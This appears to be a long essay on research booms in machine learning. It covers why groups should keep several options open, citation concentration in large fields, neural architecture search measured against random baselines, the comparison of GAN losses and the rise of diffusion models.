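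A better supported idea is that a group should keep several options open for a while before choosing. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many factors that help groups solve problems, including personal inertia, noisy communication and sparse networks, work by delaying agreement.

Machine learning shares its results quickly and widely, so everyone can see a bad early score. A boom may keep its own method from being dropped too soon, since hundreds of people with a stake in it will not all give up after one disappointing paper, but it does nothing to protect other methods. So Zollman's argument is a better defence of the few people who keep working on an unfashionable method than of the crowd working on the popular one.

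### Too many papers to notice the good ones

All these defences depend on other people noticing when an attempt succeeds. In the example of 200 projects, suppose the field overlooks half of its successes. Each project then has a 0.5% chance of producing something valuable that gets noticed, and the chance of at least one such result falls from 87% to 63%. A field that ran only 100 projects but noticed every success would have about the same chance.

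Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, give reasons to expect that larger fields overlook more new ideas. Readers with too many papers to get through judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. New ideas also compete with each other, so if many arrive at once, each may attract a little local interest but none enough to spread through the field.

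They tested this on 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations among them. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the bottom half's share fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%.

The most-cited papers also kept their places for longer in larger subjects. Chu and Evans compared the ranking of each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order doesn't change. The predicted correlation was 0.25 for a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one with 100,000. They also counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on. The predicted share of disruptive papers fell from 49% to 13% over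 the same range.

They also found that in small fields, a paper that eventually reached the top 0.1% by citations typically took about nine years to get there, compared with less than a year in the largest fields. That fast rise looks rather like the beginning of a boom. Successful papers in large fields seem to win readers quickly rather than gradually, so an idea that needs several years of patient attention may never get it.

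Field size may not be the whole cause, because fields age as they grow. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say they can't directly rule out that young fields explore and then settle on a productive set of papers. The uncontrolled figures imply that a tenfold increase in papers raises the ranking correlation by about 0.25. When they control for the year and for differences between subjects, the increase is 0.09, a little over a third as large. They also found that individual authors cite the top papers more as their field grows, which is evidence that newcomers don't account for the whole change.

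Citations are an imperfect measure of progress. Chu and Evans themselves note that the same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, though hardly anyone would call that field stagnant. The paper describes a way to measure quantities of protein, and people can keep citing a useful tool while they discover new things with it. Chu and Evans's data also stop in 2014, before most of the GAN boom and before the other three booms began, and they compare whole subjects rather than crowded and uncrowded methods within one subject.

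A blog post about the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), finds the hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for new tools that individuals or small laboratories can easily check, such as deep learning. That is a fair reply for improvements as large as the one that made deep learning popular. It's less convincing for small gains, because people don't always check the results they could, as the copied baseline scores in metric learning show.

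### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement depends on evidence that differs from one boom to the next. The first question is whether any variants beat simple baselines under equal conditions. If none do, the number of attempts doesn't matter. The 200-project argument can hold even when the average variant is useless, but it requires that a few variants beat the baselines and that the field can tell which ones they are.

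A failed idea may have been wrong or just too early, and Kitcher's historical examples show how hard it is to tell which at the time. Joseph Priestley kept defending the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly all chemists had given it up, and he was wrong. Alexander du Toit defended continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, but the theory was later accepted. In machine learning, early ideas often lack computing power or data, so a failure is more informative if somebody repeats the test once those are available.

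The two sides also disagree about whether fewer people would have found the same recipe. Independent rediscovery is useful evidence on this question. If three of 200 projects found a recipe separately, there would be about a seven in eight chance that at least one of the three would remain if a random half of the projects had never happened. The case for a large crowd is much stronger if only one project found the recipe and its members joined the field because of the boom.

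To show that a boom was a poor bet, a critic has to show that someone could have foreseen the outcome. That takes objections that people raised at the time, or an easy test that they could have run but didn't, such as a random baseline. Finding one sceptic who turned out to be right isn't enough, because every method has sceptics, including the methods that worked.

The last dispute is about whether alignment research corrects itself in the same way as the rest of machine learning. Researchers can test an image classifier on new photographs, so they can find out that they were wrong about it, even if it takes years. No benchmark directly measures whether a system will behave as intended once people can no longer check its work, so two of two hundred independent attempts might succeed without anyone being able to tell which two.

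## Neural architecture search and the random baselines

A random baseline is a simple test of whether a neural architecture search (NAS) algorithm is useful. Three teams ran versions of this test in 2019, two to three years after Zoph and Le's paper started the boom, and most of the algorithms did poorly.

### How the searches work

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides these systems into three parts. The search space is the set of architectures the algorithm may choose from. The search method determines which of them to try, and the evaluation method estimates how good each one is.

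Researchers usually search for a cell, a small block of operations, and then stack copies of it to make a full network. In one standard search space for language models, a cell has eight nodes. The first node has one possible input, the second has two, and so on, and each node applies one of four functions. That gives 8! × 4<sup>8</sup>, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. But people chose the number of nodes, the four functions and how the cells fit together, so they did a lot of the design work before the search began.

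Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning as their search method. The network that generates the designs, called the controller, writes out an architecture as a series of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. The system trains that architecture from scratch, measures its accuracy *R* on validation data, and moves the controller's weights in the direction

(*R* − *b*) ∇ log *p*(*a*),

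where *p*(*a*) is the probability the controller gave to architecture *a* and *b* is a running average of earlier scores. Architectures that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Zoph and Le's 800 graphics processors ran for roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days in total, where a GPU-day is one processor running for one day. NASNet, a later system that searched for a cell, still needed about 2,000.

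ENAS, which Pham and colleagues introduced in 2018, reduced the computation for a search to about half a GPU-day by sharing weights between architectures. It treats every architecture as a path through one large network, so all candidates that contain a given convolution use the same weights for it. The system alternates between training these shared weights on sampled architectures and training the controller on the scores the samples get with those weights. It then trains only the best architecture from scratch.

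DARTS, by Liu and colleagues, does without a controller. Wherever the network has to use one of several operations, DARTS runs all of them and mixes their outputs:

*y* = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *p*<sub>*o*</sub> *o*(*x*), with *p*<sub>*o*</sub> = exp(*α*<sub>*o*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*α*<sub>*j*</sub>).

Each operation *o* has an adjustable number *α*<sub>*o*</sub>, and a larger number gives it a larger share of the mixture. This turns a choice between separate operations into a smooth problem that gradient descent can handle. DARTS adjusts the *α* values on validation data while it trains the ordinary weights on training data, and at the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares. A simple version took 1.5 GPU-days on CIFAR-10. A more exact version, which also estimates how the ordinary weights would respond to a change in *α*, took 4 GPU-days. Both needed another GPU-day to compare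 the results of several runs.

Weight sharing let a search that had needed a company's data centre run on one machine, so many more people could join the boom. But this relied on architectures ranking in about the same order with shared weights as they do when trained separately, which few papers had checked.

### Giving random search a fair budget

Earlier papers had compared their algorithms with only a small number of randomly chosen architectures. The ENAS paper tested one, and the DARTS paper tested 8 on its language task and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS.

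Their first version used early stopping. It trained many random architectures briefly, kept the best quarter, trained them for four times as long, and repeated. In nine GPU-days it tried over 700 architectures on CIFAR-10. The second version used weight sharing without a controller. It trained the shared weights on random architectures, used those weights to score thousands more architectures, and retrained the best from scratch. The table gives test error on CIFAR-10, with averages taken over ten training runs of the chosen architecture.

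| Method | Average error (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, early stopping | 3.03 ± 0.13 | 2.85 |
| Random search, weight sharing | 2.85 ± 0.08 | 2.71 |
| ENAS, as published | – | 2.89 |
| DARTS, as published | 2.76 ± 0.09 | – |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78 ± 0.12 | 2.62 |

In their introduction, Li and Talwalkar compare the 2.85% error of random search with early stopping to 2.89% for ENAS. But 2.85% is the best of ten runs, which averaged 3.03% with a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points. If the runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten should fall about 1.54 standard deviations below the average, at 2.83%, so 2.85% is about what luck would produce. The published ENAS figure comes without an average, so these numbers don't show which method was better. That is still a poor result for ENAS, which was supposed to beat random choice clearly.

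DARTS did better than random search in the rerun, with an average error 0.25 points lower than that of random search with early stopping. Random search with weight sharing came closer, reaching 2.85% in a good run and averaging 2.92% over six complete searches. Li and Talwalkar had also tried several settings for it and chosen the best by test error, which makes its result look better than it should. But DARTS's published lead over random search had been 0.53 points, and with a fairer budget for random search, the lead fell to between 0.14 and 0.25.

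The language task used the Penn Treebank (PTB), a standard collection of text, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, slightly better than DARTS's 55.9 in the rerun, but it reached only 56.5 when the full search was repeated. A hand-designed LSTM variant had already beaten all of these results with 54.4, and an ordinary LSTM with well-tuned settings had reached 56.3.

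Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from leading conferences that proposed new search methods. Repeating a result exactly requires the search code, the final evaluation code, the random seeds and a record of any tuning. Six of the 12 teams had released their search code, but none had released the seeds, so none of the results was exactly reproducible. This standard is strict, and DARTS gave almost the same error on a rerun despite not meeting it. ENAS is more worrying, because its published perplexity was 56.3 and the same architecture got a worse 58.6 when others retrained it.

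### One random architecture

A weaker baseline is random sampling, which means training a single architecture drawn at random, with no search. It measures how good a typical architecture in the search space is. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared random sampling with ENAS, DARTS and NAO, the last of which learns to predict how well an architecture will perform. They ran each method ten times with different seeds. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method were no different from random sampling.

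| Measure | Random | NAO | DARTS | ENAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | 96.44 ± 0.19 | 96.86 ± 0.17 | 96.62 ± 0.23 | 96.79 ± 0.11 |
| *p*-value, CIFAR-10 | – | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| PTB perplexity (lower is better) | 60.13 ± 0.65 | 61.99 ± 1.95 | 60.61 ± 2.54 | 59.88 ± 1.92 |
| *p*-value, PTB | – | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

On the language task, no method did significantly better than a random architecture, and NAO did significantly worse. Yu and colleagues write that none of the algorithms significantly outperforms random sampling, but their tests show that ENAS and NAO did on CIFAR-10. NAO led by 0.42 points, making about 12% fewer errors than the random architecture, though another table in the paper gives slightly different averages and a slightly smaller lead. These gains are small for a method that was supposed to replace expert designers.

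The gains may be so small because the search is bad, or because the space is so narrow that it contains nothing much better. To find out which, Yu and colleagues used spaces small enough that they knew the true score of every architecture. One was NAS-Bench-101, the table of 423,624 architectures. The best of them had an accuracy of 95.06%, but the best that any of the three methods found in ten runs was 93.33%, so the methods missed better architectures that were in the space.

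That best result came from NAO and ranked 19,552nd, in the top 4.6%. Ten random draws would all miss the top 4.6% with probability 0.954<sup>10</sup>, or 62%, so NAO had only a 62% chance of beating the best of ten random architectures. The chance was 24% for DARTS and 7% for ENAS. All three still beat the average architecture, because this space contains some very bad ones. Whether a method "beats random" can therefore depend on whether it is compared with one random draw or the best of several.

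Much of the trouble came from weight sharing. Yu and colleagues ranked architectures under shared weights and again after training each one separately, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. In NAS-Bench-101 the average tau was 0.195, which means shared weights put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. In a small space of language-model cells, tau was −0.004.

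They then gave ENAS and NAO the true scores from the table instead of shared-weight scores. ENAS's chance of beating ten random draws rose from 7% to 90%, and NAO's rose from 62% to 92%. The search methods were reasonable, then, but weight sharing, the shortcut that made them practical to run, had removed most of the information they needed. Because the table supplied the true scores without further training, the experiment doesn't show that anyone could have run the better version with little compute. It does show that weight sharing was the part that needed work, which readers could not have learned from papers that reported only a final accuracy.

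### Eight methods on five datasets

Most NAS papers used CIFAR-10, so a method could look good by suiting that one dataset. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, tested eight methods on CIFAR-10 and four other image collections. For each method and dataset, they ran eight searches, drew eight random architectures from the method's own search space, and trained all of them with the method's own procedure. They then calculated

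relative improvement = 100 × (*A*<sub>search</sub> − *A*<sub>random</sub>) / *A*<sub>random</sub>,

where each *A* is an average accuracy. Because both sides share the same space and training, a clever search space or a better training schedule can't inflate the result.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Sports | Indoor scenes | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 0.74 | −0.89 | −1.06 | −0.66 | −2.48 |
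| PDARTS | 0.52 | 1.20 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.20 |
| NAO | 0.44 | −0.01 | −2.05 | −1.53 | −0.13 |
| StacNAS | 0.43 | 2.87 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
| DARTS | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| MANAS | 0.18 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 1.48 | 0.70 |
| ENAS | 0.01 | −3.44 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| NSGANET | −0.48 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 1.47 |

The search methods beat random sampling in 27 of the 40 cases, but the median improvement was only about 0.24%. PDARTS was the only method that beat random sampling on all five datasets. CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but did worse than random sampling on the other four, as one would expect if its settings suited CIFAR-10. The sports dataset has only about 316 test images, so one image changes accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points, and small differences there mean little.

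The training procedure mattered far more than the search. Yang and colleagues took eight random architectures from the DARTS space and trained them on CIFAR-10 with various tricks, including altering the training images more heavily, training for longer and widening the layers. Accuracy rose by more than 3 points from the plainest procedure to the most elaborate, while the largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With all the tricks, the best random architecture reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

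Even the choice of operations made little difference. Yang and colleagues built a deliberately poor version of the search space, replacing the efficient convolutions that researchers had selected with plain ones, and the average accuracy fell by just 0.18 points. Most of the performance seems to come from the overall arrangement of cells, which people had designed. Researchers had moved much of their expert judgement into designing the search space, although NAS was supposed to replace that judgement with computation, as Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" about general methods would predict.

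### What the best of 20 is worth

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space. The architectures averaged 97.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points. These results let us work out how much a team can gain just by picking the best of several architectures.

Suppose a team trains 20 randomly chosen architectures and reports the best. If accuracies are normally distributed, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.23 points, that is 0.43 points above the mean, so the team can expect to report about 97.46%. DARTS's average gain over random sampling on the same dataset was about 0.31 points. A paper with no search algorithm could therefore report a larger gain than DARTS did by comparing its best random architecture with an average one.

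The normality assumption isn't quite right. In 214 draws from a bell curve, the best and the worst should each be about 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. The actual best, 97.56%, was 2.3 above the mean, and the worst, 96.18%, was 3.7 below. There are more very bad architectures and fewer very good ones than there would be in a bell curve, so the true gain from picking the best of 20 is probably a little under 0.43 percentage points.

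Some of that gain would also disappear if the team retrained its winner with a new seed. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures with two different seeds, accuracy changed by 0.13 points on average. If the seed's effect is normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 0.12 points, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the total variance. The team should therefore expect to keep about three-quarters of the advantage, or 0.32 points, so picking the best of 20 does find better architectures, if crudely.

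Fully training one of these networks took Li and Talwalkar about 1.5 GPU-days, though, so training 20 would take about 30, several times as much as DARTS needs. The selection effect is a reason to distrust comparisons between a best result and an average one, but it doesn't prove that random search is better for someone with only a few GPU-days.

Researchers could have found this out sooner. People who tuned ordinary hyperparameters already knew that random search was hard to beat, and Li and Talwalkar point out that choosing an architecture is a special case of hyperparameter tuning. The ENAS and DARTS teams even ran random baselines, but not large enough ones. So the later search algorithms look like a poor bet even given what was known at the time. The evidence is weaker against the earliest and most expensive searches, which trained every candidate separately and so avoided the problem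 with weight sharing.

### What lasted

The boom's evaluation tools have held up better than most of its algorithms. Yu and colleagues needed NAS-Bench-101 to show that ENAS and NAO improve when given accurate scores. But tabular benchmarks like this each cover a limited space of architectures and a few small datasets, so people can overfit to them as they did to CIFAR-10.

Lindauer and Hutter turned the criticisms into a checklist in 2019. Researchers use it to report whether they released their code, compared against random search, used the same training procedure for every method, and ran the search several times. Yang and colleagues add that papers should report accuracy with and without training tricks, give the average and spread of accuracy for random architectures in the search space, and include the time spent tuning the search algorithm in the total search time. The search times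 reported for all eight methods they tested left out this tuning.

Search was also useful where the goal was speed on a particular device and not just accuracy. Google's MnasNet (2018) measured how long each candidate took on a real phone and rewarded the controller with

accuracy × (time / target time)<sup>*w*</sup>,

where *w* is a small negative number, so slow networks lose some of their reward. Engineers have weaker intuitions about which layers will be fast on a given chip, which leaves more for an algorithm to find. The first two MobileNets, a family of image classifiers for phones, were hand-designed. For the third, in 2019, Google's researchers combined this kind of search with manual changes. They also used search to find the smallest EfficientNet, then made larger versions by increasing its depth, width and image size together according to a fixed rule.

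People used both families in practical systems for years, so they count as lasting methods. It is harder to say how much credit the search deserves. EfficientNet also had its scaling rule and a strong training procedure. Yang and colleagues found that training tricks improved ResNet-50, a hand-designed network, about as much as they improved architectures from the DARTS space.

### Searching inside a trained language model

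More recent work starts from a language model that others have already trained. Such models normally use full attention, which compares each word (or part of a word) with every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size instead, so it needs much less computation on long texts, but it is worse at retrieving details. A hybrid model uses full attention in a few layers and linear attention in the rest, and its designers have to decide which layers use which.

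In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a form of weight sharing to decide which layers of a trained model should keep full attention. They added linear attention to each layer as an alternative path, trained the combined network on randomly chosen paths, and then searched for the best placement. Next they compared existing kinds of linear attention, designed a new one, and tried nine combinations of its dimensions. Their smaller model scored 60.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 60.3% for the similar-sized Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and it generated text 47 times as fast on long inputs.

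That is a large practical gain, but most of the speed comes from using linear attention of any kind. Every kind Gu and colleagues tested ran at between about 2,500 and 3,200 tokens per second, compared with 61 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The search was meant to keep the model accurate. In its last step, accuracy on mathematics ranged from 31.3% to 34.8% across the nine combinations. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of parameters, so the improvement probably isn't luck, though some of it may come from the model's size rather than its shape.

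Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, applied the idea behind DARTS to the same problem. DASH runs full and linear attention side by side in each layer and mixes their outputs with adjustable shares. One version adds a third option, attention restricted to the most recent 512 tokens. Unlike DARTS, DASH freezes all the ordinary weights and adjusts only the shares. It minimises

*L* = *D* + *λC*,

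where *D* measures how far the hybrid's predictions differ from the original model's, *C* is the expected cost of attention, and *λ* sets how much cost matters. A search takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor and uses 12.3 million tokens of text. By the DASH paper's count, Jet-Nemotron's searches used 200 billion, though they also covered choices that DASH doesn't make.

In the fairest test of DASH, Chen and colleagues trained every placement themselves by the same procedure. The scores below are from RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in long texts. GA-S2 is an earlier method that adds full-attention layers one at a time. The two-option version of DASH uses the same number of full-attention layers as the methods it is compared with.

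| Full-attention layers (of 36) | Evenly spaced | GA-S2 | DASH, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18.47 | 58.08 | 72.51 |
| 9 | 65.23 | 85.50 | 86.44 |
| 18 | 78.04 | 90.58 | 90.79 |

With five full-attention layers, placement greatly affects performance. The options differ much more than those in the narrow space DARTS searched, so search has more to offer. With 18 layers, DASH's lead over GA-S2 falls to 0.21 points, which could easily be noise, since the paper gives no spread over seeds.

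Training also affects the scores here. The evenly spaced five-layer model scored 18.47 in this test but 44.12 in the GA-S2 team's own experiments, which used twice as much text in the final training stage. GA-S2 scored 66.17 there. When Chen and colleagues trained DASH for longer to match those experiments, it scored 72.99, compared with 70.75 for the best earlier method, a relative of GA-S2. DASH's lead at five layers therefore fell from fourteen points to about two.

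Neither of these comparisons answers the question from 2019. Gu and colleagues compared their placement with evenly spaced layers, and Chen and colleagues used even spacing and a range of methods that choose layers by importance. Even spacing is a single arrangement that people thought sensible, so its score doesn't show how good a typical placement is, or how good the best of 20 random ones would be. DASH always uses linear attention in the first layer, which leaves 324,632 ways to place five full-attention layers among the other 35. The team could have drawn a few hundred at random, scored them with the same measure *D*, and trained the most promising. This matters more because even spacing scored low, and random placements might do much better.

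Chen and colleagues ran about 50 searches to choose the settings they report, which would normally raise suspicion of a selection effect. But they didn't train a final model for every search, so they can't simply have picked the search whose final model scored highest on RULER.

Some newer papers do include a random baseline. In *Structure Aware Neural Architecture Search for Mixture of Experts*, Babkin and Bakhteev (2026) searched for models made of two smaller networks, called experts, with a rule that sends each image to one of them. The images were a mix of object photographs and pictures of house numbers. Over five seeds, their method averaged 64.0% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for the best of 200 randomly chosen pairs of architectures with a random division of the images.

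That baseline changes both the architectures and the division of images, so a gain over it could come from either. When Babkin and Bakhteev separated the two in an ablation, nearly all of the gain came from sending each kind of image to the right expert. Giving the two experts different architectures added little. When the model could learn how to divide the images during ordinary training, the methods performed almost identically, at about 63%.

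### Language models as the search algorithm

A language model can also run the search itself by proposing changes to a network's code, testing them, and using the results to decide what to try next. The same selection effect applies, possibly on a larger scale. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes to a CIFAR-10 network and none of them has any effect. If the seed alone makes accuracy vary with a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the best of the 1,000 runs would still score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, an apparent gain of nearly 0.4 points. Rerunning the winner and the original network with several new seeds would expose the mistake and take little compute compared with the search.

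Choosing a random baseline is harder when a language model searches by editing code, because there is no fixed list of options to draw from and random edits would mostly break the code. A better control is to have the same model propose the same number of changes without access to earlier results, then test them all and keep the best. The model has been trained on a great deal of text about network design, so its first suggestions may be good, as random architectures in the DARTS space were, because people had already done much of the design work. If the model does just as well without feedback, the improvement came from its training and the number of tries rather than from the search.

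## Which parts of the generative adversarial network boom lasted

Newer generative adversarial network (GAN) methods struggled to beat the original, much as neural architecture search struggled to beat random choice. Google researchers reported in 2017 that none of five newer training objectives, or losses, consistently beat one from the first GAN paper, and people still train image generators with that loss in 2026. Some of the techniques that later papers added to it have also lasted.

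### The two-player game

The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into an image *G*(*z*), and the discriminator *D* outputs the probability that an image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the two against each other with the formula

min<sub>*G*</sub> max<sub>*D*</sub> E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))],

where *x* is a real image and E is an average. Training adjusts *D* to raise this value, which means giving real images probabilities near 1 and generated images probabilities near 0. It adjusts *G* to lower the value. In their experiments, Goodfellow and colleagues alternated between one step for each network.

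For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

*D*\*(*x*) = *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>*g*</sub>(*x*)),

where *p*<sub>data</sub> and *p*<sub>*g*</sub> measure how common an image is among the real and the generated ones. An image that is three times as common among the real ones gets 0.75. Against this discriminator, the value of the game is −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions match.

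In practice, the generator learns very slowly under this minimax loss early in training, when its images are worst. The images are obviously fake, so *D*(*G*(*z*)) is close to 0. Let *s* be the discriminator's raw score before conversion to a probability. The slope of log(1 − *D*) with respect to *s* has size *D*, so if *D* is 0.01, the slope is only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training the generator to maximise log *D*(*G*(*z*)) instead, which has a slope of 1 − *D*, or 0.99 in the same case. This is called the non-saturating loss, and it leaves the game's resting point unchanged.

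A GAN can also produce too little variety, a failure known as mode collapse. Goodfellow and colleagues called it "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator may turn many values of *z* into the same image. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the loss encourages this. The discriminator scores each image separately, so a single boundary may separate all the real images from all the fake ones. The generator can then do well by moving its images just across that boundary, without making them more varied. One test for mode collapse uses StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 combinations of handwritten digits. DCGAN, a standard design from 2015, generated only 99 of them.

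### Hundreds of named variants

Many of the best-known early variants changed the loss. In the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), the discriminator outputs any number instead of a probability, and training maximises

E[*D*(*x*)] − E[*D*(*G*(*z*))].

If the slope of *D* is never greater than 1, the largest possible value of this difference is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far you would have to move one distribution's probability to turn it into the other. The distance still shrinks as the distributions approach each other, even if they don't overlap at all, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays constant until they do. The first version kept the slope down crudely, by clipping every weight to a small range. Its successor, WGAN-GP, used a gradient penalty instead,

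*λ* E[(‖∇*D*(*x̂*)‖ − 1)²],

where *x̂* is a random point on a line between a real image and a generated one. The penalty pushes the slope at those points towards 1.

The least-squares GAN (LSGAN) trains the discriminator with a squared-error loss to output 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones. The generator minimises E[(*D*(*G*(*z*)) − 1)²]. DRAGAN keeps the non-saturating loss and adds a gradient penalty near the real data. BEGAN replaces the discriminator with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and compares how well it reconstructs real and generated images.

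Nobody seems to have an exact count of the variants. Volunteers kept a list of named GANs, *the gan zoo*, which its owner created in April 2017 and last updated in October 2023, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. An undated copy, Alibaba Cloud's *GAN Zoo*, lists 73 names, while Machine Learning Mastery's *A Tour of Generative Adversarial Network Models* reports many hundreds of names and thousands of papers. Many names refer to applications rather than different losses. For example, 3D-ED-GAN fills in missing parts of three-dimensional shapes.

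### Testing seven losses under equal conditions

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared the two losses from 2014 with the five newer ones. They scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues had introduced that year. To compute it, you feed real and generated images into Inception, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and record its internal features. You then take the mean *μ* and covariance Σ of the features for each set and calculate

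FID = ‖*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*g*</sub>‖² + Tr(Σ<sub>*x*</sub> + Σ<sub>*g*</sub> − 2(Σ<sub>*x*</sub>Σ<sub>*g*</sub>)<sup>½</sup>).

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means of the real and generated data plus the squared difference between their standard deviations, so lower is better. A generator that gets the mean right but produces only half the spread therefore has a worse score, which is why FID can detect mode collapse.

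All the GANs used the same architecture except BEGAN, whose discriminator had to be an autoencoder of about the same size. For each loss and dataset, the team tried 100 random combinations of settings, chose the best, and trained with it 50 more times using different seeds. Reproducing the experiments would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor. The table gives the average FID and its standard deviation over seeds, excluding outlier runs. The datasets are of handwritten digits, clothes, small photographs and celebrity faces.

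| Loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax (2014) | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating (2014) | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
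| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic and colleagues report no evidence that any algorithm consistently outperforms the non-saturating GAN. Their table doesn't fit that conclusion very well. WGAN has a lower (better) average FID than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, although its lead on MNIST is well within the noise. On faces, WGAN-GP scores 30.0 and the non-saturating GAN 55.0, a gap many times larger than the variation between seeds. In the reviews published by NIPS, one reviewer pointed out that a Wasserstein loss had the lowest FID on every dataset, and another called the conclusions too strong.

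The study better supports a weaker claim, that a loss's reputation is a poor guide to how it will do on a new dataset. WGAN-GP was by far the best on faces and nearly three times worse than the non-saturating loss on digits. Tuning also mattered a great deal, and a "bad" loss could beat a "good" one if it had more settings to try. When Lucic and colleagues chose narrow ranges of settings on Fashion-MNIST and used them on the other datasets, the non-saturating loss transferred well but WGAN was more sensitive. Someone who can do only a few runs might reasonably prefer the older loss, even if WGAN would do better after a long search.

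### What one architecture could not show

Holding the architecture fixed makes the comparison of losses fair but hides any improvement from the architecture. Lucic and colleagues acknowledge this and add that larger networks on harder data might widen the gaps between losses. Two of the boom's biggest successes came a year later, and both depended heavily on architecture. BigGAN used much larger networks and batches to generate images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. StyleGAN fed the random input into every layer of the generator to control the image's style at different scales.

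StyleGAN made that progress with the non-saturating loss from 2014 and one added penalty. Lucic and colleagues were therefore right that better GANs didn't require a new loss, but their experiment could not have identified the changes that would improve them.

Huang and colleagues later measured both kinds of change on pictures of faces. They began with StyleGAN2, which had an FID of 7.52 after a fixed amount of training. Removing its special features raised the FID to 12.46. A new loss then lowered it to 11.65, and a more modern architecture lowered it further to 7.05, a gain more than five times as large. Because they changed the loss first, these results don't show how the new architecture would have done with the old loss. They argue that only the new loss made training stable enough to change the architecture.

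### Why diffusion models took over

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. To train one, you take a real image, mix in a random amount of noise *ε*, and ask the network to predict that noise. The loss is the squared error

‖*ε*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *t*) − *ε*‖²,

where *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the noisy image, *t* is the noise level and *ε*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the network's prediction. To generate an image, you start with pure noise and remove a little at a time.

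Denoising is an ordinary prediction problem, and the right answer doesn't change during training. In a GAN, every update to the discriminator changes what the generator should do next, so the two networks can keep adjusting to each other without converging. A diffusion model also has to denoise every kind of image in the training data, and its loss goes up if it ignores one, whereas a GAN's generator can leave out whole categories and still fool the discriminator.

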